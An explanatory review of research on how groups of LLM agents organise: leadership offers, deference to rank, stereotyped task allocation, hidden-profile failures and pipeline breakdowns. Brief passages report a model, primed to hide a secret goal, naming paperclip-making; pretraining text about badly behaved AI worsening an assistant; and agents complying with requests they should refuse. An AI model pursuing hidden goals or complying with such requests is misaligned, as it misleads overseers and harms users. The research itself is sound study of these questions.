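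Experimenters can test whether agents influence one another by removing the channel between them. When Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store instead of a shared one, joint success disappeared, so the agents had been using one another's results. To test leadership in the same way, experimenters could deliver a coordinator's assignments in half the runs and withhold them in the rest.

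Premise 4 also needs qualifying, because one organising message makes another more likely mainly when its readers can use it. After reading a peer's message, Sol's agents posted about four times as much when they shared all their functions as when they shared none.

### A faint tendency in a group of ten

A larger group is likelier to contain an agent that offers to lead, and the chance grows further if the agents can offer again in every round. Suppose that each of ten agents has a 5 per cent chance per round of offering to coordinate. The numbers are invented. If all these chances are independent, the chance that at least one agent has offered within r rounds is

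1 − 0.95¹⁰ʳ

This comes to 40 per cent after one round and 92 per cent after five. A researcher who watched one agent for one round would see no offer 19 times out of 20, and might conclude that the model never offers to lead.

The result depends on several assumptions, and the table shows how changing each one alone affects the figure for five rounds.

| Assumption | Chance after five rounds |
|---|---|
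| Ten independent agents, 5 per cent each per round | 92 per cent |
| All ten agents always make the same choice | 23 per cent |
| Half of all groups have a 10 per cent chance per agent, and half have none | 50 per cent |
| Each agent's chance halves every round | 63 per cent |
| The others take up only one offer in five (chance of an accepted offer) | 39 per cent |

Whether the copies act independently matters most. Anthropic found that copies in similar situations often act alike, so ten copies may provide far fewer than ten separate chances of an offer to coordinate. Even with full independence, about a fifth of the groups with an offer in the first round would have two or more, and the agents who made them would then have to settle which of them will coordinate.

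In the third row, the tendency varies between groups, perhaps because of the model or the wording of the prompt. Waiting longer doesn't help groups that have no tendency. GPT-6 Luna may be one, since it wrote no messages in any of its 30 runs with the signed request. An average over several models or prompts may therefore describe none of the groups. In the fourth row, agents become absorbed in their own work and less likely to propose anything as time passes, so the chance never rises above about 64 per cent, however long the run lasts.

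An agent that offers to coordinate also becomes a leader only if the others accept. Wang and colleagues found very few teams with one lasting leader, so if such offers were common in their runs, the other agents seldom accepted them for long.

The example explains how a weak tendency can have a large effect on a group, but not where the tendency comes from. The 5 per cent has the same effect whether an agent offers to coordinate because it has absorbed thousands of forum threads, because developers rewarded it for being helpful, or because it sees that duplicated work is wasteful.

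### Simulators, role-players and personas

The ideas behind premises 2 and 5 predate today's groups of agents. In 2022 and 2023, several writers proposed that a language model is best understood through the characters it can produce. Andreas described language models as models of agents, a writer known as janus described them as simulators, and Shanahan and colleagues described them as playing roles. In the simulator account, the model is like the laws of physics and a character is like an object that moves according to them. On this account, the model has no goals of its own, but it can produce characters that do, including two with opposing goals.

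These accounts best fitted models that had only been pretrained, but today's agents have also had a great deal of post-training. Marks and colleagues, who credit all three, extend the idea to cover post-training. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in models that have only been pretrained, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers similar evidence about emotion. Classifiers could read emotion from the internal activity of pretrained-only models as accurately as from that of models with instruction training.

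If the Assistant derives from helpful professionals, it might behave in a group like a good colleague, reporting its progress and accepting reasonable assignments. That would help explain why agents follow a coordinator they have never encountered, but it explains less well why a group has a coordinator at all. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents, and adds that persona and situation together predict behaviour. The role of chair is part of the situation, since the same person may chair one meeting and take notes at the next. Ten copies of the Assistant share a persona, so only their situations can make one a leader and the others followers. The inheritance argument therefore depends on models having learned how situations distribute roles, but most of the evidence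 for the persona selection model concerns single characters.

*ANIMASK* (2026) tested how much of a character's behaviour comes from the assigned persona and how much from the model playing it. The researchers turned 40 books and scripts into simulated worlds, stopped each story at a chosen point, and had six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decision points, they compared the character's choice with the choice the model made without the persona. In about three out of four cases, the model's default choice was already consistent with the persona. In the rest, the model was more cautious than the character would have been. The continuations also drifted from the originals in the same direction, towards flatter stories with unresolved conflicts.

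A designer who assigns an agent the role of a forceful chief executive may therefore get a mild one. The finding also complicates the idea that agents' behaviour comes directly from human text, because characters in that text press their advantage more often, so something in the model has filtered what it learned.

Post-training is one candidate for that filter. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability various models gave to about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Models almost always predicted these responses less well after post-training than before it, and the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training also made the models' outputs more predictable, but this did not fully explain the gap. Telling a model a participant's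 age, education and other details did not improve its predictions.

This directly challenges premise 5, because it suggests that post-training moves models away from human behaviour, and does so more now than it used to. But the effects are small, and the experiments tested individual responses. A model can become worse at predicting how people answer a reasoning puzzle and still be able to run a meeting. Post-training might even make a group more orderly if it removes human error or impatience.

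Post-training may also change what a model expects of others. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between an ordinary probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model gave a probability of 88 per cent to "heads", which led to the harmless problem, and 1 per cent to "tails". Over many variants of the test, the version without post-training usually gave each about 50 per cent. The model was writing the user's words, so its preferences affected more than the Assistant's own lines. Post-training could shift an agent's expectations of its teammates in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

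Anthropic's *persona selection model* summary leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals that belong to no persona, and whether longer post-training will make them less like personas. Both questions matter more as developers begin to train groups of agents directly. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) rewarded whole organisations for their results, and team leads rose from about 1 to 11 per cent of the agents hired for building software. Zarov and colleagues supplied a chief executive from the start, and they say it is unclear how far human patterns in the pretraining text influenced the roles that emerged. Premise 5 is therefore too simple, because post-training can strengthen or weaken an inherited pattern as well as leave it alone.

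### Writing about AI teams

The term "human text" is also imprecise, because some recent training text describes AI systems, including teams of agents. MetaGPT and ChatDev, which gave agents the jobs of a software company, are publicly documented, and developers have since published many guides to systems with a planner and several workers. A model trained on such text could learn that groups of agents have a planner without drawing on anything it had read about human offices.

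Some evidence suggests that models pick up ideas about AI behaviour from writing about AI. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they consider it extremely implausible that post-training would have rewarded it. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Neither case involves organising, but models could pick up habits of organisation from text in the same way.

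In many cases the original source would still be human. ChatDev's designers copied a company and published descriptions of their system, and a later model may have learned from those descriptions. The model would then have learned the pattern at second hand, probably in simplified form, since a diagram of a planner and five workers leaves out most of what happens in an office. Other patterns may have no human original. Marks and colleagues say that the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself rarely appears in fiction, and they favour adding suitable examples of such traits to the training text. If developers do so, agents may coordinate because of what they read in pretraining without following a human pattern.

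Accounts of agent behaviour can also enter the training text of later models. Public reports now quote the HOLD and VETO rules from the July 2026 message board. If a model trained on those reports uses the same words on a new board, an observer can't conclude that it invented them or took them directly from human committees.

Researchers could separate these sources by training two otherwise identical models, one on text with writing about AI agents removed and the other on text with accounts of human meetings removed. Comparing old models with new ones is cheaper but much less informative, because newer models also differ in ability and post-training.

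### Content and disposition

Anthropic raises a different problem in the conclusion to its experiments. Humans developed norms, reputation and ways of seeking redress over many millennia to make coordination work. Anthropic argues that language models have "inherited the content of that history" but not necessarily the disposition it produced. A model might therefore be able to explain why a committee should hear a dissenter, but not make room for one unless told to.

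In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout regularly lied about things that mattered, and the agent was not warned that any scout might lie. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. According to Anthropic, every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, so the weaker models failed to apply something they knew.

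Premises 1 and 2 of the inheritance argument give good reason to expect that models know how people organise, but premise 3 requires a disposition to organise unprompted. Pretraining produces a conditional disposition to write what usually comes next in the kind of document the model is given. A model may therefore run an orderly meeting when its context looks like a meeting, but not when it looks like a list of commands. That would explain why some agents ignored an empty folder but answered a signed request.

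An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute takes this further. It argues that large models are better understood as cultural and social technologies, comparable to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, than as systems on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own. These technologies compress complicated things into summaries that people can use. The compression loses detail, and models of this kind trade worse performance in rare situations for better performance in common ones. If so, agents should readily adopt majority votes and project managers, but handle unusual institutions badly, such as a council chosen by lot. The essay is about how AI affects human society, and its view is harder to apply to a model that runs in a loop for days and acts on its own messages, because the model's summary of human institutions then has effects of its own, whether or not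 the system has motives.

Anthropic's distinction also leaves out part of how human institutions work. As Anthropic itself points out, markets, courts and peer review change what people gain or lose by being careless or dishonest, rather than making them better judges of truth. Agents usually have no reputation to lose and no colleague who will remember what they did, and a person in that position might not behave much better. So what looks like a missing disposition in agents may be partly due to a lack of consequences. Experimenters could test this by giving agents lasting names and a public record of their past reports, then checking whether agents of the same model become more careful about whom they trust and what they promise.

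## Traces of human text in how agents organise

If agents learned to organise from human writing, they should also have picked up habits that their tasks don't require. Agents that share one machine need to take turns in some order, whatever text they were trained on. But they don't need to let the most senior agent go first, so a group that did this would probably have learned it from human writing.

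The strength of such a clue depends on a ratio:

P(feature | agents inherited it) / P(feature | the task produces it)

If both explanations make a feature likely, the ratio is close to 1 and the feature is weak evidence for either. The ratio is large when the task gives no reason for the feature. We need to make the same comparison for post-training, because it can also produce habits that no task calls for.

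### Rank among copies

People defer to rank even when it has nothing to do with the task. In a 1972 experiment, the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues had pairs of Air Force enlisted personnel judge whether rectangles contained more black or more white. Each person learned their partner's choice and could then change their own. They deferred more to a partner they believed to be an officer.

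In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted the experiment for pairs of models. Both models read the same film review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Barkett then used prompts to introduce the models to each other, show them both ratings and let them revise their own. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01.

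In a pilot, the prompts described the models' credentials and expertise. The gap in deference was only 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. For the main experiment, Barkett made one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. The table shows how often each model deferred, in about 500 trials per condition.

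| Pair | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, senior and junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano senior, GPT-3.5-turbo junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano junior, GPT-3.5-turbo senior | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, equal rank | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, no ranks given | 76% | 75% |

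Giving two copies of a model different ranks produced a gap of 35 points between them. But the junior copy was partly following instructions, because its prompt said to give weight to the senior's judgement. Barkett similarly concludes that models respond to explicit statements of authority and much less to the indirect signals that sway people. Barkett links this to training in following instructions, which would make the effect a product of post-training. The ranks also concerned expertise in judging reviews, so any sensible learner might have deferred. A closer match to the 1972 experiment would be to tell a model that its partner is an Air Force officer and let it decide whether that matters.

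Barkett concludes that differences in ability override rank in mixed pairs of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1-nano, because the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo deferred about three-quarters of the time in every condition. But GPT-4.1-nano deferred just as often when the ranks were equal, and if relative ability determined deference, it should have deferred less. Barkett's measure of deference may partly explain these results, because a model can only move towards a rating that differs from its own. Two copies of the same model probably agree more often from the start, so mixed pairs have more opportunities to defer. A simpler reading is that GPT-4.1-nano deferred less when it was senior, while rank had little effect on GPT-3.5-turbo.

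### How bosses and subordinates talk

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play 14 pairs of roles in conversations of up to 15 turns. The roles were ordinary job titles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and the models were not told whose opinion counted for more. Some conversations began with one character trying to change the other's mind, while in others one character asked for something a model should refuse, such as a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and human annotators agreed with it about four times in five.

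| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a superior | Complied with a subordinate | Complied with a superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

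Superiors did better in every comparison, but never by more than 6.4 points. The effect sizes are not strictly comparable with Barkett's because the measures differ. In both studies, though, titles and credentials alone had little effect. Deference to titles can't explain why agents on the July 2026 message board carried out the successor's assignments, because the successor had no title.

The models' pronoun use is a better candidate for a trace of human text, since it doesn't help with any task. Earlier research found that leaders of small human groups say "we" more and "I" less than other members. When GPT-4.1 played the superior in a joint task, words like "we" made up 3.66 per cent of its words, against 2.94 per cent when it played the subordinate. Words like "I" made up 1.66 per cent as superior and 2.32 per cent as subordinate. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern and the two Llama models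 a much weaker one, while Qwen and Phi showed none.

The effect was also hard to remove with instructions. When Vijjini and colleagues described it to GPT-5 and told the model not to show it, the gap in "we" words grew from 0.56 to 0.69 points. A similar instruction about persuasion almost eliminated the gap between superiors and subordinates, but only because GPT-5 was now rarely persuaded by either. Superiors succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time and subordinates 1.6 per cent, so the superiors' relative advantage was about the same as before.

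The researchers also looked at whether speakers adopt each other's style, which people of lower status tend to do more. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that lower-ranking agents did this more, but the difference in the paper was not statistically significant. Vijjini told the magazine that models "are simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation".

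The paper's evidence for that explanation is weak. It attributes the effects on persuasion and compliance mainly to pretraining and the conversation itself, because these effects barely changed between a model trained on example responses and the same model trained further on people's preferences between answers. But both versions had already been through post-training, and isolating pretraining would have required a model that had been through nothing else. In both model families compared, the "I" effect reached significance only after the preference training, so post-training may have helped produce the most human-looking habit in the study.

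The researchers had also assigned all of these models their roles. The results show that models have learned something about how a principal talks to a teacher, which the inheritance argument depends on, but they don't show that a group of agents would sort itself into principals and teachers.

### Who gets which job

Agents that differ only in name and gender have no practical reason to favour one division of work over another. *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions* (Borah and Mihalcea, 2024) used 111 scenarios in which small groups share out tasks. In one, Lisa, Anna, Michael and Robert prepare a legal case. Two tasks are stereotypically male (planning the strategy and cross-examining witnesses) and two are stereotypically female (organizing the files and scheduling meetings). Each agent proposed an assignment, discussed it with the others for two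 rounds and then gave a final answer.

If the four people were each given one task at random, any of six pairs could get the "male" tasks. One pair is both men, one is both women and four are mixed, so the assignment would follow the stereotype in 17 per cent of cases, reverse it in 17 per cent and be balanced in 67 per cent. Across all the scenarios, some of which had only three people, GPT-4 agents followed the stereotype in 47 per cent of their first proposals and reversed it in 4 per cent.

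Borah and Mihalcea summarised each set of assignments as

bias = (stereotyped − reversed) / total

which is 1 if every assignment follows the stereotype and 0 if the two kinds cancel out. After discussion, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.55 for GPT-4 and from 0.53 to 0.57 for GPT-3.5, but hardly changed for Mistral 7B. In another version, the researchers privately told every agent to claim the same task for itself. This lowered GPT-3.5's initial score to 0.27, but discussion brought it back up to 0.57. Agents that tend to follow a majority would produce this kind of drift, because stereotyped proposals far outnumbered reversed ones.

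In a small case study, the researchers asked agents to choose a leader for a computer science project with two women and two men. GPT-4 agents chose a man every time. The other two models chose a man 60 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When told that the group had missed its deadline, all three models blamed a man in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, often because they assumed that the men had the most important and time-consuming work.

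This is better evidence of inheritance from human text than deference to a senior expert is. The task alone can explain why agents divide the work, but not why they give Lisa the files. However, the researchers chose strongly stereotyped tasks and told the agents to assign them. The models are also old, and all of them had been through post-training, whose examples and ratings can carry stereotypes too.

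Newer studies show that such biases persist but don't always match familiar stereotypes. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) tested single models that selected software teams and allocated their tasks, rather than agents negotiating with one another. It reports that pronouns and country affected who got which task, and that all three models were less likely to select candidates with they/them pronouns. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's success at household planning fell to 88 per cent of its usual level with a male persona and rose to 108 per cent with a female one. The gap between those two fits a stereotype, but the non-binary persona did best, at 112 per cent.

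*From Single to Societal* (2025) found that agents considered men and white people less trustworthy, and that agents from various groups favoured their own. The lower trust is hard to explain as a copy of the social advantage that men and white people usually have. It may come from the extensive criticism of that advantage in human text, or from post-training that overcorrected for older biases.

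### Typecasting without stereotypes

Agents can also come to associate one another with particular jobs without drawing on social stereotypes. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, gave identical agents numbers instead of names. A program randomly assigned them jobs, including manager, janitor and truck driver, and every job succeeded 80 per cent of the time whoever did it. The agents saw the outcomes, talked and later described which jobs suited each colleague.

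In a single run, the agents linked particular numbered colleagues to particular jobs with scores of 0.8 to 1.0. Across all runs, the links were spread almost evenly, so no number was consistently tied to a job such as driving the truck. When Guo and Xu replaced the numbers with descriptions of age, gender and appearance, the agents gave the same kinds of people the same kinds of jobs across runs. For example, a 28-year-old man with glasses scored 0.52 as a data scientist.

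A pattern that differs from run to run probably grew from accidents within each run, while one that appears in every run was brought by the agents. In some runs, Guo and Xu added a boss agent that assigned jobs based on past events, and the links became stronger. Any system that keeps giving people the jobs they have done before would have this effect.

Guo and Xu conclude that agents form stereotypes through interaction and not only from training data. But random assignment gives some agents more experience of one job than of another, and an agent asked who suits that job has little other information to use. Guo and Xu also had a language model check the logs for stereotypical thinking. It found some in 99 to 100 per cent of runs, with or without a boss, so this check can't show what causes such thinking.

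### Language and culture

Workplaces around the world differ in how openly juniors contradict a manager and how many people must agree before a plan goes ahead. If agents learn how to organise from human text, the same model might seek wider agreement, or challenge a coordinator less, when it works in a different language. The task-demand explanation predicts that changing the language would have no such effect.

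The country biases in *Once Upon a Team* concern how a model treats individuals rather than how a group makes decisions. *CuriousTogether* (2026), which is about curiosity and cultural grounding, comes a little closer to studying group decisions because it turns the characters in Borah and Mihalcea's scenarios into agents. But four agents dividing four tasks have little opportunity to develop different structures. A better test would give them a long project and count how many approve a plan before anyone acts on it.

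Translating the prompt would not be enough by itself. Japanese and Korean mark relative status in their grammar, so translation could introduce a ranking among the agents that the researchers didn't intend. Models may also be less capable in some languages, and the resulting poor coordination could be mistaken for a cultural difference. Researchers could instead vary the prompt's language separately from the country it describes, and compare how the groups make decisions rather than how well they perform.

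### Facts that only one agent knows

Human groups often make bad decisions because members talk about what everyone already knows. Anthropic tested agents for the same failure with what psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the right one.

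Anthropic ran the test 400 times with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in pooling the facts.

Although the agents' failure closely resembles the human one, simple counting produces it without any human psychology. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. They all know the same three good things about flat A and one about flat B, and each also knows a different good thing about flat B. Each agent therefore knows three good things about A and two about B. If they vote without talking, they all choose A, even though together they know five good things about B and only three about A.

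Discussion doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If each agent has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact it knows, the chance that at least one of them mentions a fact they all know is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 per cent

while the chance for a private fact is only 30 per cent. The numbers are invented, but shared facts have this advantage in any group whose members speak independently.

Both explanations therefore predict the failure, and the ratio is close to 1. Anthropic also found that performance improved with the models' general intelligence, which suggests that the weaker models lacked a skill, not that they had picked up a human habit. People tend to give less weight to a fact that only one group member mentions. In a sharper test for this tendency, researchers could remove the arithmetic by showing an agent all the facts, guaranteeing that they are true, and varying only how many colleagues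 had mentioned each one. An agent that still gave less weight to the facts with one source would show a bias that the task doesn't justify.

### Four ways to organise a programming job

Jeremy McEntire, an engineering manager, makes a bolder claim about human-like failure in *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026). McEntire gave the same programming job to agents organised in four ways. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports the results as shares of 28 tasks.

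| Organisation | Completed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 100% |
| A coordinator that delegates to workers | 64% |
| Agents that coordinate through a shared environment | 32% |
| A pipeline of specialists with reviews between stages | 0% |

The 28 tasks all belonged to a single job. In Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI*, McEntire describes that job as building the server side of an application from seven connected services, with a scoring rubric fixed in advance. Each group used the same model and had a budget of $50. An early mistake in such a job can lose a group many points, so 28 points on one rubric are much weaker evidence than 28 independent trials.

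McEntire's accounts of the pipeline's failure also differ. In *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace*, the pipeline spent the whole $50 on planning. In the Pulse 2.0 interview, it spent $1.90 and then stopped making progress. In both accounts, it produced no working code.

In the article, McEntire argues that organisations spend their time talking about work instead of doing it, and that AI trained on their output "learned to do the same". But the comparison can't test this, because all four groups used the same model and so had the same training. The differences between their scores must come from how McEntire organised them, or from chance.

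McEntire's own theory leads to the same conclusion. McEntire calls the dysfunction "substrate-independent" in the paper's subtitle, meaning that it doesn't depend on whether the members are people or machines. CIO's *True multi-agent collaboration doesn't work* (2026) quotes the paper as saying that agents failed "despite the removal of every human-specific causal factor". But the model had learned from human text, so the experiment left in place a human factor that would have to be removed to rule out learning from human organisations as the cause.

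The structural explanation needs fewer assumptions. McEntire estimates that by the end of a six-stage process, the group with a coordinator had lost about 74 per cent of the original specification. A loss of one-fifth at each stage is enough to produce that figure:

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74

The same would happen to a message passed along a line of people, or to a photocopy of a photocopy. McEntire appeals to a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

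I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, as before. Once an early stage drops a requirement, a later stage that sees only its output can't recover it.

The theorem does not imply that every stage loses information, though, and it stops applying when later agents can read the original specification. An easy experiment is therefore to let every stage open the specification. If the pipeline then succeeds, lost information was the problem. If it still plans without end, much as Hall's agents kept adding to their constitution, a learned habit becomes a more plausible cause.

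The set-up explains some of the other human-looking behaviour. McEntire designed the pipeline to replicate a corporate software organisation, so the agents did not invent its bureaucracy. In another pipeline study, reviewers acted much like a bad committee, rejecting code four times and raising 69 objections on matters of taste without identifying a single verifiable error. McEntire told Pulse 2.0 that the review metric rewarded finding objections, which gave reviewers a reason to object whatever they read.

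The coordinator in the second group behaved less like a stereotypical manager. It refused to delegate because it judged that the workers' pieces might not fit together. This happened in the group that shared an environment, where the services had incompatible connections at every boundary. A general habit of holding meetings does not easily explain why the same model planned endlessly in one structure and avoided handing out work in another.

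Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, of 260 configurations, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They held the prompts, tools and computing budgets constant while varying the group's structure and the model's ability. This design can separate the effects of structure and ability far better than one programming job can. To identify failures inherited from human text, researchers would also have to vary the models' training text, particularly if, as *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* argues, every organisation faces the same basic problems.

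### Changing the training text

The most direct test would be to remove organisational writing from a model's training text and see whether its agents still organise. None of the studies of status, stereotypes or group failure described above did this. The closest experiments, such as Tice and colleagues' work with descriptions of AI behaviour, changed training text for other purposes.

Borah and Mihalcea trained GPT-3.5 and Mistral further on 222 short examples. Half showed stereotyped task assignments and half showed balanced ones, and each came with an explanation of whether it was biased. Both models then made fewer stereotyped assignments when they worked alone. If so few examples can change how a model divides up work, the habits a finished agent has or lacks are a poor guide to what it learned in pretraining. Neither experiment tested whether a group would form leaders, votes or rules.

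Removing the relevant text would be difficult because descriptions of organisation appear in novels, news reports, laws and the comments on computer code. A filter strict enough to catch all of them would also remove much of what a model needs to plan or hold a conversation, and agents built on that model might then fail to organise simply because they were less capable. To check for this, researchers would need a second model, trained on text with the same amount of unrelated material removed. They would also have to keep examples of planners and workers out of post-training.

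Another option is to train a model only on text from a limited period, such as before 1900. Its training text would describe parliaments, armies and guilds, but not internet forums or code reviews. If its agents proposed motions and looked for seconders, but never required two reviewers for a change, they would be reproducing practices from that text. However, much less text survives from that period, so the model would probably be weaker, and developers would have to use modern examples to teach it to use tools.

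Adding a custom to a model's training text might be easier than removing one. Researchers could continue pretraining an existing model on invented documents in which the newest member of a group always takes charge. A second copy of the model would train on the same documents, but with leaders chosen in the usual variety of ways. Both models would then get identical post-training. The researchers would have groups of agents from each model work on an ordinary project, with one agent joining late and no mention of leadership in the prompt.

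No ordinary project requires the newest agent to lead, and developers have no reason to reward that arrangement. If only the first model's agents began to follow their newest member, the invented documents would be the cause. The documents would need to show the custom in many settings, because a model might otherwise learn it as a fact about one fictional place and never apply it to its own group.

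## Whether the task itself would produce the same organisation

Many projects may need a leader, though few need that leader to be the newest member. The task-demand explanation is that agents appoint coordinators, divide up work and form queues because the work goes badly otherwise. They could arrive at these arrangements through reasoning or trial and error.

### The arithmetic of a large group

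A group of n agents contains

n(n − 1) / 2

possible pairs. The 45 agents in Anthropic's search for software flaws form 990 pairs, but if each of the others deals only with one coordinator, the group needs just 44 links. A group twice the size would have 4,005 pairs and need 89 links.

Each link gives an agent more to read, and a context holds only so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 45 agents writes ten 200-token messages an hour. An agent that reads everything takes in 88,000 tokens an hour and fills a context of 65,536 tokens in about 45 minutes. With a single coordinator, the other 44 agents have very little to read, but the coordinator still has to read 88,000 tokens an hour. If four team leads each take ten agents, the group still has 44 links, but each lead reads about 22,000 tokens an hour and the coordinator only 8,000. The limited size of a context can therefore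 lead to a layer of middle management.

*The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* gives coordination overhead as 25.5 per cent for 3 agents and 69.4 per cent for 15. It also reports no variation between models, which suggests that these figures came from a formula rather than from observed runs.

A coordinator can also prevent duplicated work, which copies of one model are prone to. In the swarm where over half the agents built ray tracers or compilers, agents with similar projects had similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

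A hub needs fewer links than connecting every pair of agents in a large group, but the hub need not be a leader. A message board connects 45 agents with 45 links, and each agent can skim the titles and open only what concerns it. Counting links explains why large groups don't have everyone talk to everyone, but not why they would choose a leader over a message board.

According to *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026), a task requires coordination for a correct result only if new information can overturn earlier conclusions. The paper takes this test from the theory of distributed computing, where such tasks are called non-monotonic. Listing the flaws in a program is monotonic, because a real flaw stays real whatever other agents find. Declaring the program free of flaws is non-monotonic, because one more report can prove the declaration wrong.

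By this test, 74 per cent of 65 standard business workflows and 42 per cent of 13,417 job tasks were monotonic. Those shares depend on how Ju broke the work into parts, and a language model classified the job tasks. Agents may also coordinate on a monotonic task to save effort. The test still makes the task-demand explanation falsifiable. If the explanation is right, agents left to themselves should appoint more coordinators and hold more votes on non-monotonic tasks than on monotonic ones of the same size.

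### Problems that every organisation shares

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues more generally that any group with a goal has to solve the same problems of organising, whether its members are people or programs. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, list four: dividing the goal into tasks, allocating the tasks, rewarding the members, and getting them the information they need to act together.

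The INSEAD paper's evidence is a catalogue of failures in 1,642 execution traces (step-by-step records of agents at work). Cemri and colleagues compiled it in 2025 from seven multi-agent systems. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the catalogue contains 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. The INSEAD paper reports that these failures can be sorted "almost perfectly" into the universal problems of organising.

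*LumiMAS* (2025) describes several of the failure types, which might be sorted this way. Withholding important information and ignoring a colleague's input would both count as failures to provide information. Disregarding the terms of a task might belong under allocation.

The ease of the sorting is also a weakness, because the categories are so broad that almost any failure in a group will fit one of them. A useful check would be to have people sort mistakes made by single agents into the same categories. If those mistakes fit equally well, the near-perfect sorting is weak evidence about groups. The catalogue also includes systems modelled on companies, such as ChatDev, so we would expect it to contain organisational failures.

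The universality is partly true by definition too. Puranam and colleagues define an organisation as a group with a boundary and a goal towards which its members should contribute, then argue that any such group must have some solution to each of the four problems. They also assume that members can process only limited information and need compensation. Agents have limited contexts but aren't paid, though developers have arguably dealt with the problem of reward in advance by training models to do what people ask.

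Even if all four problems are universal, each has many solutions, as Puranam and colleagues show by comparing two kinds of encyclopedia.

| Problem | Traditional encyclopedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the goal into tasks | Editors plan the contents | Nobody divides the work centrally |
| Allocating tasks | Editors choose experts | Contributors choose for themselves |
| Rewarding members | Salaries and recognition | Interest in the work and standing among contributors |
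| Providing information | Shared offices and online tools | Online tools |

Both produce an encyclopedia, so the goal alone can't explain why one has a chief editor. Groups of agents also have alternatives, such as the system of virtual money described by the Kempner Institute, in which prices help decide which agent acts. On a set of maths problems, a group built on Llama 3.1 improved from 15.9 to 57 per cent accuracy after practice, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent. This shows that prices can do part of a coordinator's job, but not that agents would invent them, since prompts largely defined the agents' roles. The INSEAD paper leaves open which solutions would work for agents.

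*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly structured organisation. That may be true of the full list, but Anthropic's newer models merged far more of their code than older ones under the same prompts, so ability matters as well as structure.

### Groups that have read nothing

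Computer networks sometimes need exactly one machine to take charge, for example to decide the order of changes to a database. In an algorithm that Ernest Chang and Rosemary Roberts published in 1979, the machines form a ring and each sends its own unique number to its neighbour. A machine passes on any number higher than its own and discards any lower one. Only the highest number travels all the way round the ring, and the machine that receives its own number back becomes the leader.

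In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that no leader-election procedure can guarantee a leader in a ring of machines if the machines are identical, have no identifying numbers and use no randomness. The same limit would apply to agents that were exactly alike. The machines didn't learn the procedure from human text, but its designers knew about elections and named it after them. Leader election therefore shows that some tasks need a single decision-maker, but it doesn't show that a group would come up with one without being taught.

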